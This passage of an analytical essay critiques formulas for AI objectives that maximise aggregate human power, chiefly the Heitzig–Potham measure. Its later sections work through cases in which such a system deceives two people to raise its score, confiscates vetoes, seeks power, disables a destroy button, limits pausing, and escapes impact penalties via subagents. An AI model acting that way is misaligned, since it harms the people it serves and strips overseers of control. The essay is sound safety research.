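However, n/(n − 1) is also the value of λ at which the strongest person's weight reaches zero. With four workers, the weights from poorest to richest are then 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. The planner's score therefore stays the same if the richest worker gains or loses coins, as long as that worker remains the richest and nobody else's holdings change.

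In the ten-person example, equality is 0.638 and the total is 47 bits, which gives a score of 30. If the tenth person falls to 3 bits, equality rises to 1 and the total falls to 30, so the score is still 30. It would also be 30 if the tenth person had a thousand bits. The objective therefore neither rewards nor penalizes levelling down the strongest person. This results from the seemingly harmless choice to scale equality from 0 to 1.

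The simulation had a safeguard because the planner could only set taxes and the workers shared all the revenue equally. Coins taken from the richest reached the others, and a tax so high that the richest worker stopped earning would have left less to share out. The trained planner set higher top tax rates than the alternatives and scored 16% higher on the combined objective than a prominent formula from tax theory. An AI system that could weaken people directly, without passing on what they lost, would not have this safeguard.

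### People who dislike being ahead

Individuals can also be averse to inequality. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), used this aversion to explain why people in economic experiments often give up money for the sake of fairness. In their model, a person's satisfaction is the money they receive minus two penalties. One is α times the average amount by which others receive more than they do, and the other is β times the average amount by which they receive more than others.

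Consider a player who is ahead of a single opponent and throws away a dollar. The player loses a dollar of income, but the lead also shrinks by a dollar, which is worth β. If β is greater than 1, throwing the money away makes the player more satisfied. Fehr and Schmidt consider this very implausible and assume that β is below 1. (At 0.5, a player would be indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the opponent.)

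The formula sets no upper limit on α. A player with an α of 4 who is behind will give up a dollar to destroy 1.25 dollars of the opponent's money. Both players end up with less, so this is strong levelling down by the player who was already worse off.

A planner that adds up everyone's satisfaction can reward levelling down even when no individual would throw away their own money. If everyone has the same α and β, an extra unit for the strongest person raises that person's satisfaction by 1 − β and lowers the others' combined satisfaction by α. The total changes by 1 − α − β, so the planner gains from weakening the strongest person whenever α and β add up to more than 1. With an α of 0.8 and a β of 0.3, the ten-person example scores 28.3, but it scores 30 if the tenth person drops to 3 bits and 29 if everyone drops to 2.9 bits. When α and β add up to 1, the total equals equality times productivity.

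Fehr and Schmidt were describing behaviour and did not propose this sum as a social objective. It has some justification for welfare, because people who resent being behind may feel better when those ahead of them lose. That argument does not apply to human power in bits. Someone who can attain eight goals can still attain only eight after their neighbour's loss, even if the loss pleases them.

### The worst off first

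Maximin, often associated with the philosopher John Rawls, scores a state by its worst-off person. It never rewards strong levelling down, because the score falls when everyone loses power. It neither rewards nor penalizes the weak form, so the example scores 3 whether the tenth person has 20 bits or 3. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simpler case with two actions and two agents. One agent receives 1 from either action, while the other receives 1 from the first action and 2 from the second. Maximin rates the actions equally, although the second leaves one agent better off and neither worse off.

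Leximin fixes this by breaking ties. It compares the worst-off people in two states, then the next worst off, and so on until it finds a difference. The starting state and the levelled state match in the first nine places, but the tenth place is 20 in the starting state and 3 in the levelled state, so leximin ranks the starting state higher. By the same rule, it always ranks a state lower if somebody has lost power and nobody has gained any.

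Like the conditional egalitarian system described earlier, however, leximin favors cutting the tenth person's power to the level of the other nine if each of the nine gains even a thousandth of a bit. The monotonicity test does not rule this out. Sen's function would allow such a cut only if everyone ended up with more than 3.17 bits. Under a monotone formula, a change that only takes power away never counts as an improvement. The formula's weights determine how much loss a system will accept for a small gain to the weak.

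Leximin and maximin can also keep people weak when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose ten people have 3 bits of power each, and an action would raise nine of them to 10 bits and lower one, chosen at random, to 2. Each person's expected power would rise to 9.2 bits. But if the system scores every possible outcome and then averages the scores, it rejects the action under either rule, because someone always ends up with 2 bits. Nobody has taken power away, but everyone stays equal at 3 bits, far below what they could have expected.

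The system would accept the action if it averaged each person's bits first and then applied the formula. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* recommends this order for its own objective, arguing that averaging the scores cannot guarantee fairness. But averaging first hides the fact that one person or another is certain to lose. Someone who cares about how people actually end up may prefer to score each outcome before averaging, and accept a more cautious system.

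The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten people's bits together and takes the tenth root, is monotone and less extreme than leximin. It falls from 3.63 to 3 after the cut. Its weakness is that one person with zero bits makes the result zero, which leaves the system indifferent to what happens to the others. The exponential aggregate that Heitzig and Potham use for human power is also monotone.

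The table shows how the score responds when only the strongest person loses power, without falling below anyone else, and when everybody loses some.

| Formula | Weak levelling down | Strong levelling down |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, Gini index or largest gap alone | Rewarded | Rewarded if the measure falls |
| Cap on the ratio between people | Rewarded until the ratio is within the cap | Rewarded if it brings the ratio within the cap |
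| Average − λ × variance | Rewarded if the person is more than 1/(2λ) above the average | Rewarded if the others lose little enough |
| The same formula after the repair | No effect above the cut-off, penalised below it | Penalised |
| Average × (1 − λ × Gini), λ below n/(n − 1), including Sen's function | Penalised | Penalised |
| Average × (1 − λ × Gini), λ above n/(n − 1) | Rewarded | Rewarded if the others lose little enough |
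| Average × (1 − Gini)/(1 + Gini) | Rewarded in the ten-person example | Rewarded in the example if all fall to 2.5 bits |
| Equality × productivity | No effect | Penalised |
| Sum of inequity-averse satisfactions, α + β above 1 | Rewarded | Rewarded if the others lose little enough |
| Maximin | No effect | Penalised |
| Leximin | Penalised | Penalised |
| Geometric mean | Penalised unless somebody has zero bits | Penalised |

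## The Heitzig–Potham measure of human power

The measure that Heitzig and Potham published in August 2026 is monotone, so a pure loss of human power always lowers the score. But when a very powerful person loses half their bits of power, the score can drop so little that an AI system would choose almost at random between causing the loss and preventing it.

### From single goals to a decision

The measure starts with one person and one goal. The person's goal-attainment capability, C, equals 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise, C is the value that the AI system expects C to have in the next state of the world, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. C is therefore the probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a goal that someone is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of about 0.90. Six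 axioms narrow C down to a family of functions, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest one for practical reasons.

A person's power, I, adds up the capabilities for all possible goals after raising each to the power ζ:

I = log2 Σ C^ζ

ζ is the exponent, greater than 1, that makes uncertain goals count for less. Heitzig and Potham prefer a value of 2, mainly for reasons of symmetry. Someone who fully controls which of eight outcomes occurs has 3 bits. If chance decides instead, and each outcome has a probability of one in eight whatever the person does, squaring gives −3 bits. (In the full model I never falls below zero, because at least one possible goal always holds already.)

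The next step combines everyone into present aggregate power, P:

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI)

The inequality aversion parameter, ξ, sets how much more weight the weakest people get than the strongest. When ξ is 1, each person contributes the reciprocal of their number of goals to a sum. Someone with eight goals contributes an eighth, and someone with a million contributes a millionth. P is minus the logarithm of that sum, so a smaller sum means a higher P. In the ten-person example, where nine people have 3 bits and the tenth has 20, the sum is 9/8 plus about a millionth, and P is −0.170. Negative values are normal, and Heitzig and Potham suggest thinking of P as aggregate disempowerment with the sign reversed.

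Long-term power, L, extends this over time and uncertainty:

L = −log2 E[(Σ γ^t × 2^(−ηP_t))^ρ]

P_t is aggregate power t steps ahead, γ is the AI system's own discount factor, and E averages over possible futures. A larger η gives more weight to periods when people have little power, and a larger ρ makes uncertain futures less attractive. If η and ρ are both 1 and the system evaluates a single certain state, L equals P.

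Finally, the system picks an action at random, with each action's probability proportional to 2^(βQ). Q is, roughly, the L that the system expects after the action, and β is the maximisation strength. If β is 5, an action with one more bit of Q than another is 32 times as likely to be picked. With an infinite β, the system would always pick the action with the highest Q. Heitzig and Potham advise against this because their formulas almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and full maximisation could push those aspects to terrible values.

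*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) defines an earlier version of the measure with nearly the same structure. There, Heitzig and Potham mostly picked convenient functions that had the properties they wanted, whereas the 2026 version derives more of its functions from axioms.

| Quantity | 2026 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
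| Attaining one goal | C, a discounted probability | V, the probability that the goal comes about |
| One person's power | I = log2 Σ C^ζ | W = log2 X, where X = Σ V^ζ |
| Everyone's present power | P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI) | U = −(Σ X^(−ξ))^η |
| Long-term power | L = −log2 E[(Σ γ^t × 2^(−ηP_t))^ρ] | E[Σ γ^t × U_t] |
| Probability of an action | Proportional to 2^(βQ) | Proportional to (−Q)^(−β) |

U equals −2^(−ηP), so if ρ is 1 and the capabilities agree, both versions rank futures in the same order. They differ more in how they model people. In the 2025 version, people expect the worst action that the AI system has not ruled out, which gives the system a reason to make commitments. The 2026 version works with any model of human behaviour.

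### Nine axioms and one formula

The formula for P follows from a list of requirements, numbered P0 to P8.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P0, individualism | P depends only on how many bits each person has |
| P1, anonymity | It makes no difference who has which amount |
| P2 | P has no sudden jumps and rises whenever one person gains power and the rest stay the same |
| P3, independence | A person with equal power in two states does not affect which state ranks higher |
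| P4, disempowerment focus | Adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged |
| P5, delay invariance | Discounting everyone's capabilities by the same factor never changes a ranking |
| P6, inequality aversion | The Pigou–Dalton principle holds for bits |
| P7, limited trade-off | Some losses are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them |
| P8, additivity for one person | If only one person exists, power in two unrelated situations adds up |

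P0 to P3 imply that each person contributes a separate term, f(I), and that P rises with the sum of these terms. P4 makes f the same for every population size and requires f to approach zero as a person's power grows without limit.

A common delay takes the same number of bits from everyone, so P5 requires that subtracting a constant from everyone's bits never reverse a ranking. This leaves only three kinds of function. The terms can be proportional to bits, grow exponentially with bits, or have the form −2^(−ξI), which rises towards a ceiling.

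The first kind is simple addition, which fails the Pigou–Dalton principle, and the second would favour transfers of power from the weak to the strong, so P6 leaves only the third. As Heitzig and Potham point out, P7 alone would also leave only the third, because it caps what one person can contribute. P4 is enough too, since under the first two kinds an all-powerful newcomer would add an infinite amount. P8 then fixes the logarithm on the outside.

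So rejecting only one of P4, P6 and P7 doesn't help a critic who finds the formula too harsh on the strong. The axiom to question is P5, though it looks like a technicality. The geometric mean of people's bits, for example, satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle but fails P5, because it ranks two people with 1 and 16 bits above two people with 3 and 5 bits, but reverses that order if everyone loses half a bit.

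It seems reasonable that a delay affecting everyone equally should not change which distribution is better. But P5 also makes the relative weights of two people depend only on the gap between them in bits. With ξ at 1, an extra bit for someone with 3 bits counts 131,072 times as much as an extra bit for someone with 20. The ratio is the same for people with 103 and 120 bits, although someone with 103 bits could attain more goals than anyone could ever use. Anyone who thinks inequality matters less once everybody has plenty should reject P5.

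### What the measure rules out

Because P is monotone, it penalises losses that everyone shares as well as losses at the top. If n people have the same power, the formula simplifies to:

P = ξI − log2 n

When each of them loses one bit, P falls by ξ bits, however many people there are. The measure therefore penalises equal disempowerment in full. This is clearest in the four states of the ten-person example, with ξ at 1:

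| State | Sum of reciprocals | P |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.125 | −0.170 |
| The nine raised to 20 bits | 0.00001 | 16.678 |
| Tenth person cut to 3 bits | 1.25 | −0.322 |
| Everyone cut to 1 bit | 5 | −2.322 |

The gap-closing objective described earlier gave the last three states the same score. P separates them by many bits and ranks them in the order a designer would want. If β is 5 and the system makes a one-step choice between leaving everyone alone and cutting everyone's power to 1 bit, it is about 1,700 times as likely to leave them alone.

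L has the same property, because it rises whenever P rises at some moment without falling at any other. A system may still weaken people for a while if it expects this to lead to more power later. L also doesn't depend on who holds the power at each moment. If a strong and a weak person swapped places every day, P would be the same each day as if they never swapped. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first calculates each person's power over a lifetime and then combines the results across people. The two methods give identical results when ξ, η and ρ are all 1 and the discount factors match.

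### Small penalties at the top

Cutting the tenth person from 20 bits to 3 lowers P by only 0.152, even though that person goes from about a million goals to eight. P would fall by the same amount if each of the ten people lost 0.152 bits, or a tenth of their goals. With β at 5, the system is 1.7 times as likely to spare the tenth person as to make the cut. If those are its only two options, it makes the cut 37% of the time.

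Even this preference disappears if others gain slightly. Suppose the cut also raises each of the other nine people from eight goals to nine. The sum of reciprocals is then 9/9 + 1/8 = 1.125, a millionth less than at the start. P therefore rises very slightly, even though only nine goals are gained and more than a million are lost.

Partial cuts lower P far less. Cutting the tenth person from 20 bits to 10 leaves them with about a thousand goals, a thousandth of what they had, but lowers P by only 0.00125 bits. In a one-step choice with β = 5, the system is only 1.004 times as likely to spare them as to make the cut, so it makes the cut 49.9% of the time. Making the loss permanent does not make the system more likely to spare them, because extending both alternatives indefinitely changes L by the same amount for each. If the system faced ten such choices in a row at the same odds, the tenth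 person would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of avoiding every cut.

The policy spreads its choices over all available actions, and most of those presumably have nothing to do with the tenth person, so the system would not constantly attack powerful people. But if three of four otherwise equivalent actions weaken that person as a side effect, the system will weaken them about 75% of the time. Raising β is an awkward remedy, because β would have to be about 800 to make sparing the person even twice as likely as the partial cut, and that comes close to the full maximisation that the soft policy was meant to avoid.

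Sen's welfare function from the previous section multiplies average power by one minus the Gini index. It treats the full cut to 3 bits much as P does, as equivalent to everyone losing 0.17 bits. But it treats the partial cut to 10 bits as equivalent to everyone losing 0.1 bits, about 80 times the figure for P. Under P, nearly all of the penalty comes when the strong person's power gets close to that of the weak.

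### Should the strongest count for so little?

Heitzig and Potham intended this result. Their main worry is disempowerment, so they give the most powerful people little weight, and none in the limit of unlimited power. They defend the strong inequality aversion by appealing to minimal individual rights, mainly the protection of a person's last remaining choice.

P also gives little weight to gains by people who are already powerful. If the tenth person went from 20 bits to unlimited power and nobody else lost anything, P would rise by about a millionth of a bit. A system using P therefore has practically no reason to serve the powerful, which is what inequality aversion was supposed to prevent. But it also has no reason to stop them from becoming more powerful, unless their gains reduce what other people can attain.

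The defence is strongest when the power at the top benefits only its owner. If that power also protects other people, as the safety inspector's vetoes do, whether the defence holds depends on how accurately the AI system can predict what those people would lose. In the example, a 0.09% increase in the number of goals that each of the nine can attain is enough to offset the partial cut. No model of a society is likely to be that accurate, so errors in estimating the effects on weaker people would often determine whether the system cuts a stronger person's power.

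A smaller ξ would give the strongest people more protection. For each cut, the table shows how many bits each of the ten people would have to lose for the outcome to be equally bad.

| ξ | Tenth person cut from 20 to 10 bits | Tenth person cut from 20 to 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.00125 | 0.152 |
| 2 | 0.000005 | 0.076 |

Simply adding the bits would give 1 and 1.7. A ξ of 0.1 seems a fair compromise on these numbers, but it would weaken the protection of a person's last choice. The 2025 version recommends a ξ of at least 1 because of that protection. The 2026 version requires only that ξ be positive.

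The extreme weights appear only between people whose power differs greatly. For people with similar power, Heitzig and Potham give a rule of thumb for ξ = 1. If someone with many options loses one, two extra options for another person with the same number are enough to compensate. If the other person has twice as many options, it takes five extra options.

The choice of scale contributes a lot to the extreme weights. Heitzig and Potham chose the exponential form partly because it works neatly on both scales, bits and goals. Adding the same number of bits to everyone is the same as multiplying everyone's goals by the same factor, and it never changes a ranking. When ξ is 1, P is the logarithm of the harmonic mean of everyone's goals, minus log2 n.

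However, inequality aversion means something different for bits than for goals. Adding up bits already favours an equal distribution of goals, because the logarithm makes each extra goal add fewer bits than the last. P6 requires a further aversion to unequal bits. As a result, when ξ is 1, one extra goal for someone with eight counts about 17 billion times as much as one for someone with a million. A designer who only wanted goals to be spread more evenly could stop at adding bits, and the system would still strongly resist halving anyone's power.

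### Dividing resources

Power often depends on resources that an AI system can hand out, such as money or computing time. Heitzig and Potham worked out how a system using their measure would divide a fixed amount of a resource between two people. The split depends on how many bits of power a person gets from a given amount.

An equal split gives the highest score if each additional unit adds the same number of bits as the one before, or fewer. Suppose the system has 20 units to divide between two people, and each unit gives one independent yes-or-no choice. The units could be money that people use to pay others to make choices in their favour. The total is 20 bits however the units are divided. If each person gets 10 units, they have 10 bits each and P is 9. If one person gets everything, they have 20 bits, the other has none, and P is almost exactly 0.

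Heitzig and Potham also consider a more detailed model, in which the world has many features, each with two possible settings. An agent controls each feature and sets it by coin toss unless somebody spends one unit to choose the setting. A person's goals may concern any combination of features. They show that an equal split still scores highest when the number of units is even, including when the measure gives very specific goals much more or less weight than vague ones.

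The result can reverse if resources become more productive the more of them a person has. If two people share one unit and each person's power in bits is the square of their share, the system gives everything to one person. An equal split would give each person a quarter of a bit, making the sum in the formula 1.68. Giving everything to one person leaves them with one bit and the other with none, making the sum 1.5, and lower sums are better. In a variant where having almost nothing is especially bad, the system gives about 14% to one person and the rest to the other.

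These cases are less alarming than they look, because under the squaring rule concentration gives a higher P only when the amounts involved are tiny. If the system has ten units instead of one, an equal split gives each person 25 bits after squaring, so P is 24. Full concentration leaves one person with no power, so P is close to 0.

### Who counts, and how many

These calculations assume a fixed set of people. Every person with finite power adds something to the sum, so removing a person from the set always raises P. By P4, removing someone has exactly the same effect as giving them unlimited power.

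The measure is designed to protect the weakest people, but it gives its best scores when they are missing from the list. In the ten-person example, removing one of the nine raises P from −0.170 to almost exactly 0, and no amount of help for that person could raise P more than that. Removing all nine raises P to 20, which is higher than the 16.7 the system would get for raising the nine to 20 bits.

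This doesn't reward killing people, as long as the list stays fixed. Someone who has died would still be on it with zero bits and would add 1 to the sum, as much as eight people with 3 bits each. The danger is that the AI system or its designers could leave people off the list. A model built around a company's customers or one country's residents omits everyone else, and the omission can't be detected from P. Heitzig and Potham expect population ethics and the question of who counts as human to cause problems in very large settings.

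Births raise the opposite problem. If an eleventh person with 3 bits joins the ten, nobody is worse off, but P falls by 0.152, the same as when the tenth person loses all but eight of their goals. If the list grows with the population, the system has a reason to prevent births unless it expects each new person's presence to raise other people's power enough to offset the fall.

Dividing the sum by the number of people would partly solve this problem. Doubling the population without changing the distribution of power would then leave the score unchanged, whereas the current formula lowers it by one bit. But removing a person with less power than average would still raise the score, and the new formula would violate P4.

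Population size also affects how strongly the system favours sparing any one person. In the group of ten, cutting one of the nine from 3 bits to 1 lowers P by 0.415 bits, and with β at 5 the system is 4.2 times as likely to spare that person as to make the cut. In a population of a million people with 3 bits each, the same cut lowers P by about four millionths of a bit. The ratio falls to 1.000015, so the system is almost as likely to make the cut as to spare the person, even if that person is among the weakest.

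The ranking doesn't depend on population size, so a perfect maximiser would still spare the person. A designer could restore the original caution by increasing β in proportion to the population. For a population of a million, β would have to be several hundred thousand. An action that raised everyone's power by a thousandth of a bit would then beat its alternatives by odds with more than a hundred digits, so the policy would effectively no longer be soft for decisions that affect everyone.

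### Caveats and missing tests

Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme, especially on inequality. They leave to future research the effects of the parameters and people's ability to influence what others can attain. They also warn of "wishful thinking", in which the system's training or its choice of possible goals produces a convenient but inaccurate picture of how much people can do.

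Some side effects follow from the measure even when the picture is accurate. Heitzig and Potham construct a case in which each of two people does best by yielding if the other insists and insisting if the other yields. When both correctly predict what the other will do, the one who insists is certain to attain their goal, and the one who yields attains theirs a third of the time. The AI system can convince each that the other will insist, so that both yield and each succeeds three quarters of the time. One person's chance of success falls and the other's rises, without either knowing why. Because this raises P by about 1.5 bits, the system has an incentive to deceive them.

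The 2026 version also says the system might refuse to let people switch it off, increase inequality between people and AI systems, and redistribute power between people. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power as L measures it, but this argument works only for someone who already trusts L. The 2025 version predicted that such a system would "not disempower humans (by definition)", and the corresponding list in the 2026 version omits this claim. The definition does not support the claim for individuals, since P can rise while one person loses nearly all their power.

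Both versions call for thorough, independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the approach fail. No such test of P seems to have appeared yet. The 2026 version announces a companion paper on estimating the measure in large environments and testing it empirically. The most closely related follow-up, by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, considers only one human, so it doesn't test how the measure combines many people's power.

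Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that a system maximising people's capabilities can game the choice of which goals to count, and they announce a separate manuscript on this failure and a possible repair. The problem could be especially serious for P, because P is so sensitive to small changes among the least powerful people. If the system's model split one of each of the nine people's eight goals into two, each person's count would rise from eight to nine. Nobody could do anything new, but the higher counts would be enough to offset cutting the tenth person from a million goals to eight.

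## How power can stay with AI systems that are not counted

Ten people can have equal power because nobody rules them, or because one ruler has left them all with none. Political writers noticed this long before anyone tried to measure power in bits. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes compared subjects before their sovereign to servants before their master, all equal and without honour. He was defending absolute rule, so he did not mean this as a complaint. Montesquieu was more critical in *Spirit of Laws* (1748), where he wrote that men are equal both in a republic and under a despot, but in the republic "because they are everything" and under the despot "because they are nothing".

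From this observation, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), drew a distinction between horizontal equality of power, which compares private citizens with one another, and vertical equality, which compares them with officials. A totalitarian dictatorship can have perfect horizontal equality, because its "private citizens have equal political power: none". One-party states usually take care to give every citizen exactly one vote for the one party. Full vertical equality looks unattainable, since giving every American voter as much power over national affairs as a junior member of Congress would require abolishing representative government.

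A measure that covers only humans is horizontal in this sense. If an AI system holds the ruler's position, the measure compares the subjects with each other and leaves out the ruler.

Dworkin describes one way vertical equality could still make sense. A person's impact is the difference they make by their own vote or choice. Their influence also includes the difference they make by leading others to choose as they do. Senators always have more impact than their constituents. But suppose they vote only as most of their constituents wish, and frequent elections and inexpensive recall procedures hold them to it. A senator's own opinion then affects the vote no more than any constituent's, so influence is roughly equal.

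A very capable AI system could relate to people as the senators do to their voters, if it used its capacity only as people asked. The Heitzig–Potham measure rewards this, because people's own bits would rise. However, it doesn't require anything like the elections and recall procedures that keep the senators obedient from outside.

### A dominant AI system and slightly stronger people

Suppose an AI system has to choose between two futures for ten people. In the first, each person has 3 bits of power and no AI system can do much more than they can. In the second, each person has 3.1 bits, but a dominant AI system has 60 bits. With the inequality aversion parameter ξ at 1, present aggregate power, P, is −0.322 in the first future and −0.222 in the second. The AI system making the choice therefore prefers the second, in which each person can attain about 8.6 goals instead of 8. It would have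 the same preference if the dominant AI system had 600 bits, because Heitzig and Potham make P depend only on the power of individual humans.

The measure can still reflect the danger indirectly. Long-term power, L, includes what people will be able to do later, so L falls if the dominant system might one day take away everybody's options. Suppose η and ρ, the parameters for aversion to periods of low power and to uncertainty, are also 1, and consider a single later moment. The two futures then score the same if the second has a 0.95% chance of leaving everyone with zero bits. If the risk is any lower, the system accepts it in return for 7% more goals per person.

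That tolerance shrinks quickly when people have more to lose. If they had 20 bits each, an extra tenth of a bit would justify a risk of only about one in 16 million. This is a strength of the measure, but it depends on a forecast that may come from the AI system whose power is in question. If that system predicts with certainty that it will behave well, it puts the risk at zero.

### Options that last only while the AI system cooperates

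Heitzig and Potham calculate what a person can attain under the policy the AI system actually follows. Suppose a person can attain 8 goals alone and 1,024 with the system's help. As long as the system predicts that it will help, the person has 10 bits of power. They would also have 10 bits if they owned tools that let them attain the same 1,024 goals unaided.

All 10 of the assisted person's bits count, even though 7 would disappear if the system stopped helping. A system that could either hand over the tools or provide the service therefore has no reason to prefer handing them over, and it will tend to keep them if the service works slightly better.

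The difference between human and AI control is clearest in the earlier example, where one person's vetoes held nine others to 3 bits each instead of 5. The vetoes lowered the others' scores because the measure averages over the goals the veto holder might have. For the AI system, the measure uses only the system's policy and does not average over possible goals.

Now suppose the AI system confiscates the vetoes, keeps them, and predicts that it will never use them. The nine rise to 5 bits each, the former holder falls to 11, and P rises by 2 bits. P would rise by exactly as much if the system abolished the vetoes. With the maximisation strength β at 5, the system is about a thousand times as likely to confiscate the vetoes as to leave them where they are, but no more likely to abolish them than to keep them. (The policy is partly random, so the system might expect to use a veto now and then,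 which would make abolition slightly better.)

An objective meant to stop power from concentrating among a few people can therefore give an AI system a strong reason to collect that power itself.

Commitments offer some protection. Suppose a person can pursue each goal alone, with a 50% chance of success, or rely on an AI system, which is certain to work if the system cooperates and certain to fail if it doesn't. Someone who expects the worst will act alone, and each goal then counts as a quarter of a goal, because the measure squares the probability. If the system binds itself to cooperate, the person can rely on it and each goal counts in full, which adds 2 bits to the person's measured power.

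Heitzig and Potham made the people in the 2025 version this cautious to create the incentive, not because they thought the assumption realistic. The 2026 version has a more general result about a single, perfectly rational person who assigns some probability to anything the system has not ruled out. They prove that a fully maximising system can do no better than to commit in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway.

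A binding commitment reduces AI-held power, because the system can no longer withdraw its help. But the system has an incentive to make one only when people distrust it. If people already expect it to cooperate, they rely on it without a commitment, and it gains nothing by making one. The system may also bind itself to a policy that includes keeping the vetoes.

### Inadvertent power seeking

An AI system can also become even more powerful relative to people while helping them. Heitzig and Potham call this inadvertent power seeking. Their example is a system that does research and tells a person what it finds. The person can't understand some of the findings, so only the system can use those directly.

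Suppose each round of research adds 1 bit to the AI system's capacity and 0.1 bits to everyone's power. After 30 rounds, people who started with 3 bits have 6, or 64 goals instead of 8. A system that started with 30 bits has 60, so the gap between it and each person has doubled from 27 bits to 54.

The system could instead have kept to research that people can follow. If that added 0.09 bits per round to everyone's power and nothing to its own, people would end up with 5.7 bits, and P would be 0.3 bits lower than with the other programme. In a one-step choice between the two, with β at 5, the system would be almost three times as likely to pick the research that mostly benefits itself.

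Heitzig and Potham say in a footnote that it is debatable whether a power-seeking system is a problem if human power grows too. The people in the example can attain eight times as many goals as before, which few would call disempowerment. The point is less convincing if attaining those goals depends on a system that people can neither understand nor correct.

"Inadvertent" also describes only part of the incentive. A system that expects to use additional money, computers or knowledge on people's behalf has a reason to acquire these things deliberately, because a more capable system can usually do more for people.

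### The pause button and the destroy button

An AI system that maximises human power may also protect itself from the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham study this in a model with one person, one AI system and two buttons. The person has y bits of power while the system is active and a smaller number, x, while it isn't. One button pauses or restarts the system, and the other destroys it. The system decides which buttons work.

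Each working button gives the person one more bit, because their possible goals include whether the system runs and whether it survives. With both buttons, the person has y + 2 bits while the system is active. The system assumes that, at every step when they can, the person will choose to pause it with probability p and to destroy it with probability q.

A working pause button therefore adds a bit of choice, but the person loses the system's help during a pause. A working destroy button also adds a bit, but a person who presses it is left with x bits forever. Heitzig and Potham find that in most cases the system disables the destroy button. The system leaves the pause button working unless p, q or the value of its help is too large.

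In the numerical case, the person has 100 bits with the system's help and 90 without it, and the system discounts the future by 1% per step. Unless the chance of destruction is negligible, the system disables the destroy button and allows pausing only if p is below about one in eleven.

That figure doesn't follow from the measure's own formulas. With ξ and η at 1, a moment when the only person has y bits should add 2^(−y) to L, a total that the system tries to keep low. The appendix that derives the result uses 1/y. A fall from 100 bits to 90 should make a moment 1,024 times as bad, but using 1/y makes it only about 1.1 times as bad.

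Reworking the comparison with the formula for L gives a simple condition. If the system's help is worth d bits and γ is its discount factor, it leaves the pause button working only if:

p < 1/(γ × (2^d − 1))

The table shows the highest p at which the system allows pausing, for a person who has 100 bits with its help.

| Value of the system's help | With the appendix's formula | With the formula for L |
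|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | No limit | No limit |
| 2 bits | 50% | 34% |
| 5 bits | 19% | 3.3% |
| 10 bits | 9.2% | 0.1% |

With the formula for L, the limit in the published case is about one in a thousand instead of one in eleven. The limit for the destroy button is much lower. If the person almost never pauses the system, the system leaves the destroy button working only if q is below about one in 400,000 per step. Weaker aversion to low power makes the system more tolerant. For example, the limit for pausing rises to about 7% if ξ times η is 0.1 instead of 1.

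So the qualitative result still holds, but the system lets people pause it much less readily than the published number implies. It also disables the buttons of the people who seem likely to use them. A button counts as power because the person could press it, but the system has more reason to disable the button when the person is more likely to press it.

The system itself estimates d, the value of its help. Beyond the first few bits, each extra bit of usefulness it attributes to itself roughly halves the largest chance of a pause that it will accept. Dependence has the same effect, because if people lose the skills they would need without the system, x falls and d rises.

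The model also treats a press of the button as a random event, so it does not distinguish someone who has discovered a dangerous fault from someone who presses the button by mistake. The calculation does not include the optional hedges that Heitzig and Potham suggest against a failed or corrupted system.

People want a destroy button mainly for cases in which the system is wrong about its own value. This weakens the argument for disabling the button as a safety measure, which depends on the system's estimate being right. If the system really is worth 10 bits to a person, destroying it permanently leaves them with about a thousandth of their goals. In Dworkin's example, voters could recall a disobedient senator, but here the system decides whether people can destroy it.

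### Successors and other AI systems

The framework contains one AI system and a set of humans. Every other AI system, including copies of the first system and any successor it builds, is part of the environment. The first system predicts what the other systems will do and how this will affect people, but it gives those systems no power score.

Impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing the world or its own power too much, have a similar gap. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains how *subagents*, additional agents that the system creates, can undermine these penalties. One such penalty, attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of test goals, so an agent that gains a lot of power gets a large penalty. But the agent may be able to build a subagent that shares its real goal and gains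 the power instead. As long as the original agent's own ability to pursue the test goals stays the same, there is little or no penalty.

The Heitzig–Potham measure does not penalise power held by any AI system, so a system has no incentive to hide power in a successor or to avoid building a powerful one. The subagent problem would appear if a designer tried to fix the measure by penalising only the system's own power. A system with 30 bits of power could then build a successor with 60 and avoid the penalty by staying at 30 itself.

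Successors also change the result about the buttons. If a successor would go on helping the person just as well, the person would lose little if the original system were destroyed, so the original would have much less reason to disable its destroy button. In the model, the highest q it would accept rises from about one in 400,000 per step to one in 200. The person could still only choose which AI system to depend on, because pressing the button would move power from one system to another. An observer might nonetheless take the original's acceptance of the button for obedience.

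### Does AI-held power disempower people?

An AI system may be able to gain power without anybody losing any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales warns against concluding too quickly that humans lose power when AI systems gain it. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the second party loses by definition, but one party can gain power to do things without reducing anyone else's. For example, someone who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich, but patients can also do more than before.

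The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power to do things, since money and technology help with almost any goal. A separate argument is needed to show that humans would lose power. For instance, AI systems might take resources that people need or use their new abilities to control people. Bales distinguishes three forms this loss could take.

Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a good daily life, including food, shelter and friendships. Bales considers it most likely if AI systems have goals with no natural stopping point, so that they always seek more resources. The Heitzig–Potham measure captures incapacitation well, because incapacitated people can attain fewer goals.

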